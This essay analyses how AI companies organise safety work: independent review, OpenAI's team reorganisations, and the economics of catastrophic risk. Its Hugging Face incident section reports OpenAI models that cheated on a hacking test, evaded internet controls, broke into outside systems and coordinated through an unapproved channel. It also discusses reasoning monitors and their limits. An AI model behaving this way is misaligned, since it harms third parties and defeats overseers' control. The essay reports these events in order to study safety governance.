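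The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and have sole power to grant exceptions to them. It would also analyse hazards across the whole system, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. These powers come close to a veto, because a programme manager who wanted to fly with a part that broke the standards would need the authority's permission. The investigators also wanted the authority to do its own technical work so that it would not depend on the programme's account of a problem.

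NASA then gave its chief engineer and its safety chief a line of authority separate from the programmes. In June 2006 both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some foam on its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the shuttle flew safely in July. The two officials had not pressed their objections further because the crew could have taken shelter on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle. The safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since even a dangerous flight usually ends well. But everyone knew who had objected and why, and who had taken responsibility for going ahead. During Columbia's flight, the engineers' worries had never reached the top of NASA as a clear objection that someone had to accept or overrule.

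Banks provide broader evidence, because there are many of them and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested them all at once. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), scored American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk departments. Groups with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and less risk of extreme losses. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. Neither result proves that independence caused the difference, because a cautious bank is more likely to set up a strong risk department and would probably have made fewer bad loans even without one.

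The main objection to an independent check is that it can become isolated. Product teams may treat its staff as inspectors and tell them as little as possible. The reviewers then learn about problems late, ask for changes that don't fit the product, and lose arguments on technical details. A veto doesn't solve this problem, because reviewers can't use it against dangers they haven't heard about. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) makes the related point that a central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and nobody acts on them.

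### Combining access with independence

To report a flaw, a safety team must learn about it and then be willing to report it, so its chance of reporting the flaw is the product of those two probabilities. In a hypothetical example, a service team learns about 90% of serious flaws but reports only half of those because it doesn't want to upset the product team, so it reports 45% overall. An independent team that learns about only 50% but reports 90% of those also reports 45% overall. A mixed team that manages 80% on both reports 64%. A company might therefore accept a little less access in return for much more independence, or the reverse.

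A company can get some of both by embedding safety staff in product teams but giving them a separate reporting line. A safety engineer sits with the product team and goes to its meetings, but a safety manager outside the team decides her pay and promotion, so the product lead can't directly punish her for an objection. The arrangement works less well if her manager knows her work only through what the product lead says about it. She may also come to identify with the product team because she sees its members every day. Moving her to another product every year or two would help with that, though she would lose some useful product knowledge with each move.

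Banks and other large companies often use a more formal mixture called the three lines of defence. The managers who run a business form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Specialists in areas such as risk and compliance form the second line, which helps and challenges the first. Internal auditors, who report to the board, form the third and check whether the other two are doing their jobs. The Institute of Internal Auditors revised the model in 2020 and wrote that the auditors' "independence does not imply isolation".

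Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied the model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). Researchers and product developers would be in the first line, specialists who advise and question them in the second, and an internal audit team in the third. Schuett argued that this could reveal risks nobody was responsible for, make risk management more effective, and give the board a source of information besides executives. He based these arguments on the model's design, since he had no AI companies in which to measure its effects. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers has since adopted a similar division of responsibilities.

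Many safety teams would span more than one line. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is first-line work because it helps build the product, while deciding whether the model refuses them reliably enough is second-line work. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems until July 2026, was responsible for both. His work covered model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Combining the two kinds of work under one manager makes it easier to turn a test result into a fix, but a bad result then reflects on the manager who has to report it.

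The three-lines model has failed badly in banks. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards wrote that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission found that banks had blurred responsibilities between the lines, and that risk and compliance staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. An AI company could make the same mistake by assigning the second and third lines to people whom product leads can ignore.

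Companies can also bring in outside evaluators. METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI reviewed the text. The two had agreed, but only informally, that OpenAI would check just for confidential information. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on such information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight.

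In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed soon afterwards, feared that the company would use their dismissals as a reason to retreat from the promise. In November OpenAI went ahead with a pilot involving METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It published protocols on disputes, conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and publication. The assessors have their own employers, which makes them harder for OpenAI to influence than its own staff. They still depend on OpenAI for access, and none of them approves launches.

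OpenAI's nonprofit parent has much greater formal power. When the company restructured in 2025, it made commitments to state attorneys general that left the nonprofit in control of safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors those commitments, saw early signs that the nonprofit was not exercising the oversight the commitments called for. The group is critical of OpenAI, but it has identified a real weakness of independent checks, which is that directors can have the authority to stop a company and still seldom use it.

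### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has closed or rearranged four safety teams since 2024. Three dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people can, or with more capable systems.

| Team | Its job | What happened | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI much more capable than people | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 | Other research teams |
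| AGI readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 | Several departments |
| Mission alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone | OpenAI disbanded it by February 2026 | Other teams |
| Preparedness | Testing models for catastrophic risks and planning safeguards | Its head moved in July 2026, and OpenAI denies disbanding it | Separate leads for separate risks |

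The first three teams did work that no product team had requested. They did not review launches, so closing them did not remove an independent check on products. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI readiness work, wrote when he resigned that neither OpenAI nor any of its rivals was ready for AGI. He also complained of limits on what he could publish. OpenAI gave part of the AGI readiness work to its chief economist, according to Fortune (2024). An economist can study how AI affects jobs, but it is less clear who took over telling executives that the company wasn't ready.

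OpenAI moved the seven employees on its mission alignment team to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist and left that summer. A team of seven could not have checked much, but these closures suggest that safety teams are easy to close when their work isn't tied to a launch, product or formal decision.

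Preparedness came closer to an independent check, because its tests fed directly into OpenAI's decisions about whether a model was too dangerous to release. But it never had a veto, and its leaders changed often. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on reasoning, The Information reported. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in early 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and he led the team for about five months. None of the three lasted a full year, which left them little time to build the trust a service team needs or the authority an independent one needs.

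The reporting line changed too. Earlier in 2026, Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on raising money, supply chains and data centres, The Information reported. In July, Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke, at first as interim head of safety systems, and reported to Glaese, who reported to Chen. OpenAI had announced in 2025 that Chen would be responsible for progress in both capability and safety, and for turning research into products faster (OpenAI, 2025).

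By July, both executives above the head of safety were also responsible for making models more capable, which is typical of the service view. Under the European code, a company should have a risk executive who does not also run research or products. Neither Glaese nor Chen would qualify, although OpenAI may have given the role to someone else.

### Two readings of the Preparedness change

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Engadget corrected its story and apologised, saying in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) that it understood the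 only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web also published the denial, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division of work by subject.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. The 2026 arrangement was also less new than the headlines suggested. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI already spread its preparedness work across several teams, which focused on areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. The 2026 arrangement divides the work by type of danger instead of by task. If the biology lead now both tests models and helps design the safeguards, the tests will probably draw on deeper knowledge of biology, but the lead will also be assessing safeguards they helped design.

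On the favourable reading, OpenAI moved risk experts closer to the researchers who build the models and kept one person in charge. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI then became more cautious, restricting work on Astra in August and cancelling GPT-6.1 in September after its own researchers raised problems. Jain, the new head of safety, explained the cancellation in public and so evidently had some power.

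The departures that summer are also weaker evidence against OpenAI than they first appear, because safety leaders were not the only senior staff leaving. Heidecke, Achiam, the ethics lead Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, all left within about two months, but Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer were leaving as well.

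The unfavourable reading is that OpenAI gave up its clearest owner of catastrophic risk just as its models were becoming dangerous. The company called the change "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". One source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that OpenAI was not paying enough attention. The commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* argued that the number of departing leaders mattered much less than the structure they left behind. OpenAI's greater caution in August and September is compatible with this reading, because its models had just broken into another company, which would have alarmed executives however the company was organised. The Next Web also pointed out that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision.

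The Next Web proposed watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or leaves others to discover it. That would test the company's openness, but it would be weak evidence about the safety team, because a chief executive can announce a pause that no safety team requested.

A disagreement between Jain and her bosses would be more informative than her power to stop models that they also want to stop. If she opposed a launch that Glaese and Chen wanted, could she take her objection to the board without their permission, and would the board receive it in her own words? It would also help to know who sets her budget and whether the three risk leads earn more when a model ships on time.

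Another test is who signs an assessment that covers all the risks together. A model might be fairly good at both hacking and hiding its reasoning. The cybersecurity lead and an alignment lead could each find the ability in their own area acceptable, although the combination might be much more dangerous than either alone. If Jain has the time and authority to reject such a model, the favourable reading is mostly right. If she only collects her leads' separate conclusions, nobody is responsible for judging the combined risk.

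OpenAI could settle part of the question by publishing how many times a year its safety staff recommend against a launch or ask for a delay, and how often its leaders refuse. Publishing these numbers would not reveal anything about its models.

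## Whether the service view suits catastrophic risks

On the service view, the business sets the friction budget. Executives decide how much delay and expense to accept from safety work, much as they decide how much to spend on marketing, and the safety team does what it can with that. OpenAI gave the commercial reasoning in its policy newsletter in August 2026, when it wrote that building models people can trust is "essential to delivering better products". The argument for leaving the decision to the business has four premises:

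1. The harm falls mainly on the company or its customers.
2. The harm happens often enough for the company to learn from it.
3. The company can repair the harm.
4. Product leaders can judge the safety team's estimates.

If all four are true, a company that does too little about safety soon loses money, finds out why and corrects itself. Its safety team needs no special powers, because executives already have good reason to listen.

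### The four premises applied to two risks

Product risks include a coding assistant deleting a customer's files without asking and a model helping someone with no training make a contagious pathogen.

A customer who loses files can complain, ask for a refund or switch to a rival, so the company pays for much of the harm and knows whom it hurt. If its product helped cause an epidemic, most victims would be strangers to the company. The company would face lawsuits and probably new laws, but it would bear only a small part of the total loss.

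If customers use the assistant a million times a day and it deletes files once in 10,000 uses, about 100 people a day have a reason to complain. Within a week the company knows the failure rate, and a week after a fix it knows whether the fix worked. It can't learn about the pathogen this way. Suppose each launch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an epidemic. The company would have a 99% chance of seeing no epidemic in 100 launches. If the true risk were ten times higher, that chance would still be about 90%, so executives would learn almost nothing about which figure was right from 100 launches without an epidemic.

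The company can often restore deleted files from a backup, and it can retrain the assistant before most customers run into the problem. It could withdraw the other model, but that would not stop the pathogen from spreading.

A product leader can check the safety team's estimate of how often files disappear by counting complaints or repeating the test. She can't check the team's claim in either way if it tells her that a launch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an epidemic. If another expert said 1 in a million, she couldn't tell who was right. The safety team can't check its figure against experience either, and the team may be exaggerating.

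### Two invented examples

The numbers in the next table are made up. In the first example, engineers find an ordinary flaw they can fix cheaply. In the second, a long delay would remove a very small chance of a catastrophe. The company in the second example is worth $1 trillion, so it can't lose more than that. The losses to society include the company's own.

| | Ordinary flaw | Possible catastrophe |
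|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm if the company does nothing | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Loss to the company | $50 million | $1 trillion |
| Loss to society | $60 million | $10 trillion |
| Cost of preventing the harm | $2 million | $300 million |
| What prevention is worth to the company | $5 million | $100 million |
| What prevention is worth to society | $6 million | $1 billion |

Preventing a harm is worth the chance of the harm multiplied by its size. Fixing the flaw is worth $5 million to the company and costs $2 million, so executives who care only about profit will fix it. Society would also want it fixed, so the decision is the same even though the company ignores $10 million of harm to other people.

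The delay is worth more than three times its cost to society, but only a third of its cost to the company. If *p* is the chance of the harm, *H* its size and *V* the company's value, prevention is worth

$$p \times \min(H, V) \ \text{to the company} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p \times H \ \text{to society}$$

The two amounts are similar as long as *H* is smaller than *V* and falls mostly on the company and its customers. Once *H* is larger than *V*, the company's amount stops growing. If the delay costs $300 million, society should want it when the chance of catastrophe is above 3 in 100,000, but the company should want it only when the chance is above 3 in 10,000. When the chance is between those two figures, a safety team that serves the business well will not ask for the delay.

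In the second example, the safety team's estimate of the risk is correct and the executives fully believe it, but they still launch. Better evidence would not solve this problem unless it showed that the risk was much higher.

### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

In law, a person or firm is judgment-proof if they could not pay the damages a court might award. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such people and firms have too little reason to be careful and too much reason to take up dangerous activities, because they can lose only what they own. They also have less reason to buy insurance, because it would partly cover damages they would never have had to pay themselves.

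A typical judgment-proof firm is small, such as a haulage company with one old lorry and a contract to carry chemicals. But an AI company worth $1 trillion is also judgment-proof for a $10 trillion harm, just as the haulier is for a $10 million fire, because neither could pay the full damages.

Governments can require such firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance, or they can set safety rules directly. The first two would work for many AI accidents but not for the second example, because no insurer could pay out $10 trillion. That leaves safety rules about what a company must do before it trains or releases a model. Inside a company, the nearest equivalents are a binding threshold and a safety team with a veto, since neither depends on the company's own calculation of profit.

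The comparison with a haulier omits that executives and researchers would suffer in a global catastrophe along with everyone else, and some AI executives say publicly that they fear one. People who expect to share the harm have a reason for caution that doesn't appear in the company's accounts. But each of them would bear only a tiny part of the harm, while the profits from launching first go mostly to a few companies. Executives and researchers may also trust their own company's safeguards more than an outsider would.

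### Learning from near misses

Defenders of the service view can reply that catastrophes rarely come without warning. A failure that could kill millions may first appear as one that takes a few engineers a weekend to deal with, and a company can learn from the small version. The second premise would then hold even for harms that have never happened. METR, an outside evaluator, wants companies to log incidents in which AI agents act against their developers' intentions and to investigate the worst of them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

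The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best test case so far for whether the service view suits catastrophic risks. While trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into some of the company's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Hundreds of copies of the main model worked together through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

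There had been smaller warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the tests resumed after security staff repaired the affected system. The leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the messages between agents were.

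OpenAI also learned about the break-in late. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

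Two employees had warned top executives months earlier. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could be released on time. Reporters saw the messages, but the claim that the company added no security measures in response rests on the employees' word. A large company also receives many warnings, and it is easy to pick out the right one afterwards.

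Still, the two employees had identified the right problem. OpenAI already had a system that monitored models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI did learn from the large incident, and now requires this monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible, and writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who has to respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Those rules address the mistake of 27 June, when people who saw a warning had to decide for themselves whether it justified interrupting the run.

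The company learned very little from the near misses of May and June until another company was harmed. A company learns from a near miss only if someone recognises it, tells the people who can act, and persuades them that acting is worth the delay. A safety team bound by a launch schedule may struggle to persuade them, as the executives' reply to the two employees suggests.

The lessons may also be narrow. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, thought the new measures were "probably enough to prevent the current generation of agents from causing harm", but he asked how OpenAI would keep up as models improved. Some dangers may also produce few near misses. A person who used a model to make a pathogen, for example, would try to leave no record of it. By contrast, companies can now study many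 cases of agents breaking rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* mentions 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute recorded in its tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

The cost of a near miss can be a poor guide to the danger. Forlini reported that experts estimated OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the incident. The later delays to its research probably cost much more. In September, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, in a passage quoted by Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Executives who based next year's friction budget on this year's costs would allow far too little for an accident of that size.

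In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts increase a company's liability by awarding punitive damages for a smaller harm if the same conduct also risked a catastrophe that the company could never pay for. In the second invented example, the delay is worth $900 million more to society than to the company. Suppose that launching without the delay also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident of the same kind. If a court would award $9 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the company's expected losses from launching would rise by $900 million, and the delay would be worth as much to the company as to society.

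This depends on courts awarding very large sums. After the report about the ignored warnings, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that punitive damages would be high if anyone sued OpenAI for harm done by its agents. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) compared the case to the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. A California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford in 1978, but the judge cut the sum to $3.5 million.

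### Reputation and a stock market listing

A company can lose customers, staff and investors long before a court rules against it. Once its shares trade publicly, bad news can reduce its value within minutes. Defenders of the service view can therefore argue that an accident would cost the company much more than the damages it has to pay, and that executives already have strong reasons to prevent one.

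This is a good argument about accidents that a company would survive. It is weaker for the second example, in which the company already loses everything it has, because the $1 trillion includes the value of its reputation. Concern for reputation still helps indirectly if measures that prevent embarrassing accidents also make catastrophes less likely, as better monitoring of agents probably does.

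A listing also makes delays more visible to investors. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its investors had disagreed about Amodei's warnings about AI even before the listing. According to Axios, some wanted him to tone them down, while another found them credible and doubted that anyone else in the industry would speak so candidly.

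Amodei thinks a good reputation can spread safe practices. He wrote that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This would give safety teams at other companies a useful argument, though mainly for practices that job candidates can see from outside. Candidates are unlikely to hear, for example, that a company gave its testers two more weeks.

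David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei was worried about the risks, but not enough to delay the share sale. He also rejected Amodei's comparison between METR's monitoring of Anthropic and the regulation of banks, because bank regulators can impose serious penalties, while METR can damage a company's reputation but can't fine it.

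Investors may have broader interests than the company does. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of firms would lose money on most of them in a $10 trillion catastrophe, so it should want the delay in the second example even though the AI company does not. To get that delay, the fund would have to learn of the decision in time and be willing to intervene, but few shareholders know anything about a launch before it happens.

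### Many cheap measures

Another reply is that safety staff should stop thinking about expensive delays, because a team that asks for cheap measures can get most of what it wants even from a company that cares only about its own losses.

To test this, suppose that in the second example five separate safeguards are available, each costing $10 million and halving whatever risk remains. The first is worth $50 million to the company, the second $25 million and the third $12.5 million. The fourth is worth only $6.25 million, so the company stops at three. Those three cost $30 million and remove seven-eighths of the risk. Removing the rest with the delay would then be worth $125 million to society but cost $300 million, so even society should no longer want the delay, although the company adopted the safeguards for selfish reasons.

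The company still does too little. The fourth and fifth safeguards would be worth about $63 million and $31 million to society, and the company buys neither. But the disputed spending is now $20 million instead of $300 million, and a safety team could probably win that argument.

The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If a model that can get past one filter can usually get past the other two, three safeguards may reduce the risk by little more than half. The safeguards can also weaken together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company's ability to rely on monitoring models' written reasoning was "progressively diminishing" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

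The Hugging Face incident supports the case for measures that take little effort, because two relevant safeguards required no new discovery. OpenAI already used the main missing safeguard elsewhere. It also found afterwards that the instructions and surrounding software it normally uses with ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack the test's infrastructure.

However, the company had put these protections on the products its customers used. Models in internal tests earned no revenue, so a safety team that measures its success by helping products launch had less reason to check them. Easy measures work well together only if someone is responsible for applying them everywhere, including where there is no revenue.

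### Teams that block too often

A team with the power to insist on delays may use it too often and end up with less influence than a team that can only advise. A team that judges catastrophic risks correctly will nearly always seem mistaken, so this objection is stronger for those risks than for ordinary ones.

Suppose the team in the second example demands the same $300 million delay before each of 20 launches, all with the same risk. The delays cost the company $6 billion and are worth $20 billion to society. But there is a 99.8% chance that no catastrophe would have happened even without them. Executives would see twenty expensive delays and no sign that any had been necessary. They might well cut the team's powers, and product teams might start calling new models minor updates to avoid review.

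This is a serious argument against giving a safety team an unlimited veto. It is a weaker argument for letting the business set the budget, because executives would also be reacting to the absence of disasters, which is very weak evidence about the risk. A company could instead limit the veto to a few dangers and write down in advance what evidence justifies using it. It could also make the delays shorter and cheaper by starting the tests earlier.

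The events of 2026 include no clear case of a safety team blocking too much. At OpenAI, the staff on call in June had a reason to stop a test but let it continue. The company has since moved towards pausing by default for the most severe alerts, and it eventually wants shutdowns in such cases to be fully automatic. With an automatic system, safety staff don't lose goodwill by stopping a colleague's work, but researchers who lose a day to every false alarm will still look for ways around it.

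### Careless rivals

Amodei rejects a complete stop. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. According to eWEEK, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that slowing down "worsens your positioning in the race". If the most careful company slows down, the delay could make the world less safe.

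A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) put numbers on this. Suppose a company thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if it moves quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The argument holds if the estimates are right, but several companies can believe the same thing about themselves, and each would have a reason to keep racing even though they can't all be the most careful.

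A short delay also affects the race much less than a complete stop does. In the second example, suppose that a rival might take the lead during the delay, and that its models carry an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe, or $10 billion of expected harm. The delay is still worth its $300 million cost to society if it raises the rival's chance of taking the lead by less than seven percentage points. If the increase is ten points, the added expected harm equals the delay's whole benefit.

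Safety staff should therefore take this objection seriously when they ask for a delay. But it concerns harm to everyone, which a company leaves out when it considers only its own losses. An independent safety team could weigh the danger from rivals too, and would have less to gain from overestimating it. The objection is also a reason for common rules. Besides calling for voluntary slowdowns, Pachocki wanted companies' own safety policies to become mandatory. He considered the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly to be that people will need them for defence.

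### Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company moved the start from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

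Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough for them, and it had limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing. It gave evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access like that of employees. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve the next ones. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects such as alignment.

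These measures count against the idea that a company will accept friction only when it has just had an accident or when the friction benefits its business. Anthropic announced them less than two weeks after its shares began trading. No rule required them, since in February the company had given up its promise to pause. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

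Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. Another reader on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that an employee would probably expose it. Transferring staff is stronger evidence of sacrifice, because it takes skilled people away from work that Anthropic's competitors are still doing.

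The effect on the world may be much smaller than the burden on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that delaying the pretraining run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explained that Anthropic was continuing its other research and development during the six weeks. The group was more hopeful about the 14-day wait. If the wait stayed in force throughout the rapid progress the group expects, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

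These estimates come from a model of a process nobody has seen, and the group says they are very uncertain. They also measure only time. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay would have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later than they would have without it. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, made a similar point about OpenAI's pause in August. She argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, Axios reported, so a fixed number of weeks is the wrong measure.

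Amodei's decision still shows how much depends on one person. He could delay a training run because he runs the company. A safety team under a less worried chief executive would have had to show that the delay was good for business, which it probably could not have done in a close race. Lifland's group wants governments to be able to block dangerous training and releases. The group expects such a system to have huge problems but thinks that would be better than trusting companies to weigh the risks in the public interest.

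### Harms that fit neither class

Some harms, such as the Hugging Face incident, satisfy only some of the four premises. The first premise failed because the harm fell on another company, but the damage was limited and largely repairable. Ordinary liability can deal with such cases, because OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and would then have a financial reason to prevent a repeat.

Psychological harm to a small share of a very large user base is harder to deal with. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company now reports more than a billion users. At the same rates, a billion weekly users would include 1.5 million people in the first group and 700,000 in the second.

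Many of these people would have been unwell without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. But if its replies made things worse for one in a hundred of the first group, that would be 15,000 people a week. No single case would be a global catastrophe, and the product would look safe to almost everyone who used it.

The victims are users, so the first premise seems to hold. But most of them pay nothing, and someone who depends on a chatbot may use it more than a healthy person. If the company earns more when people spend longer with the product, for instance through advertising, its revenue could rise with the harm. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its chatbot more flattering, showed that a change can be bad for some users even if it does well with users on average.

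Such harm happens often enough to study, but only in a large sample. A trial with 500 people has a 47% chance of including nobody from the 0.15%. A trial with a million people would include about 1,500, but product managers who looked only at average satisfaction could miss the problem even if the model served all 1,500 badly. They would have to measure that group separately, and someone would have to decide before the trial that it was worth measuring.

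The company can repair the product after a bad result, but it can't undo a suicide. Product leaders can judge the safety team's estimates if the team has good data, though it is hard to show that the chatbot caused a person's crisis. The team's position is weaker here than it would be with deleted files, but much stronger than it would be with a pathogen.

A safety team in a service role can do much of the work on these harms, because addressing them requires changes to the product's design and access to the product team's data. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, with stronger safeguards and features meant to encourage healthy use. A company can define teenagers by age, and parents and lawmakers care about them. Adults in distress are harder to identify and have fewer advocates.

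The service view works less well for deciding how much of this harm is acceptable. A product leader whose targets depend on how often people return has a reason to choose a high limit, or to report the harm as a percentage that looks tiny. Someone without those targets could set the limit as a number of people and require the product team to act when the estimate goes above it. The company could check this limit against new data every week, which it could not do with a limit on the risk of an epidemic.
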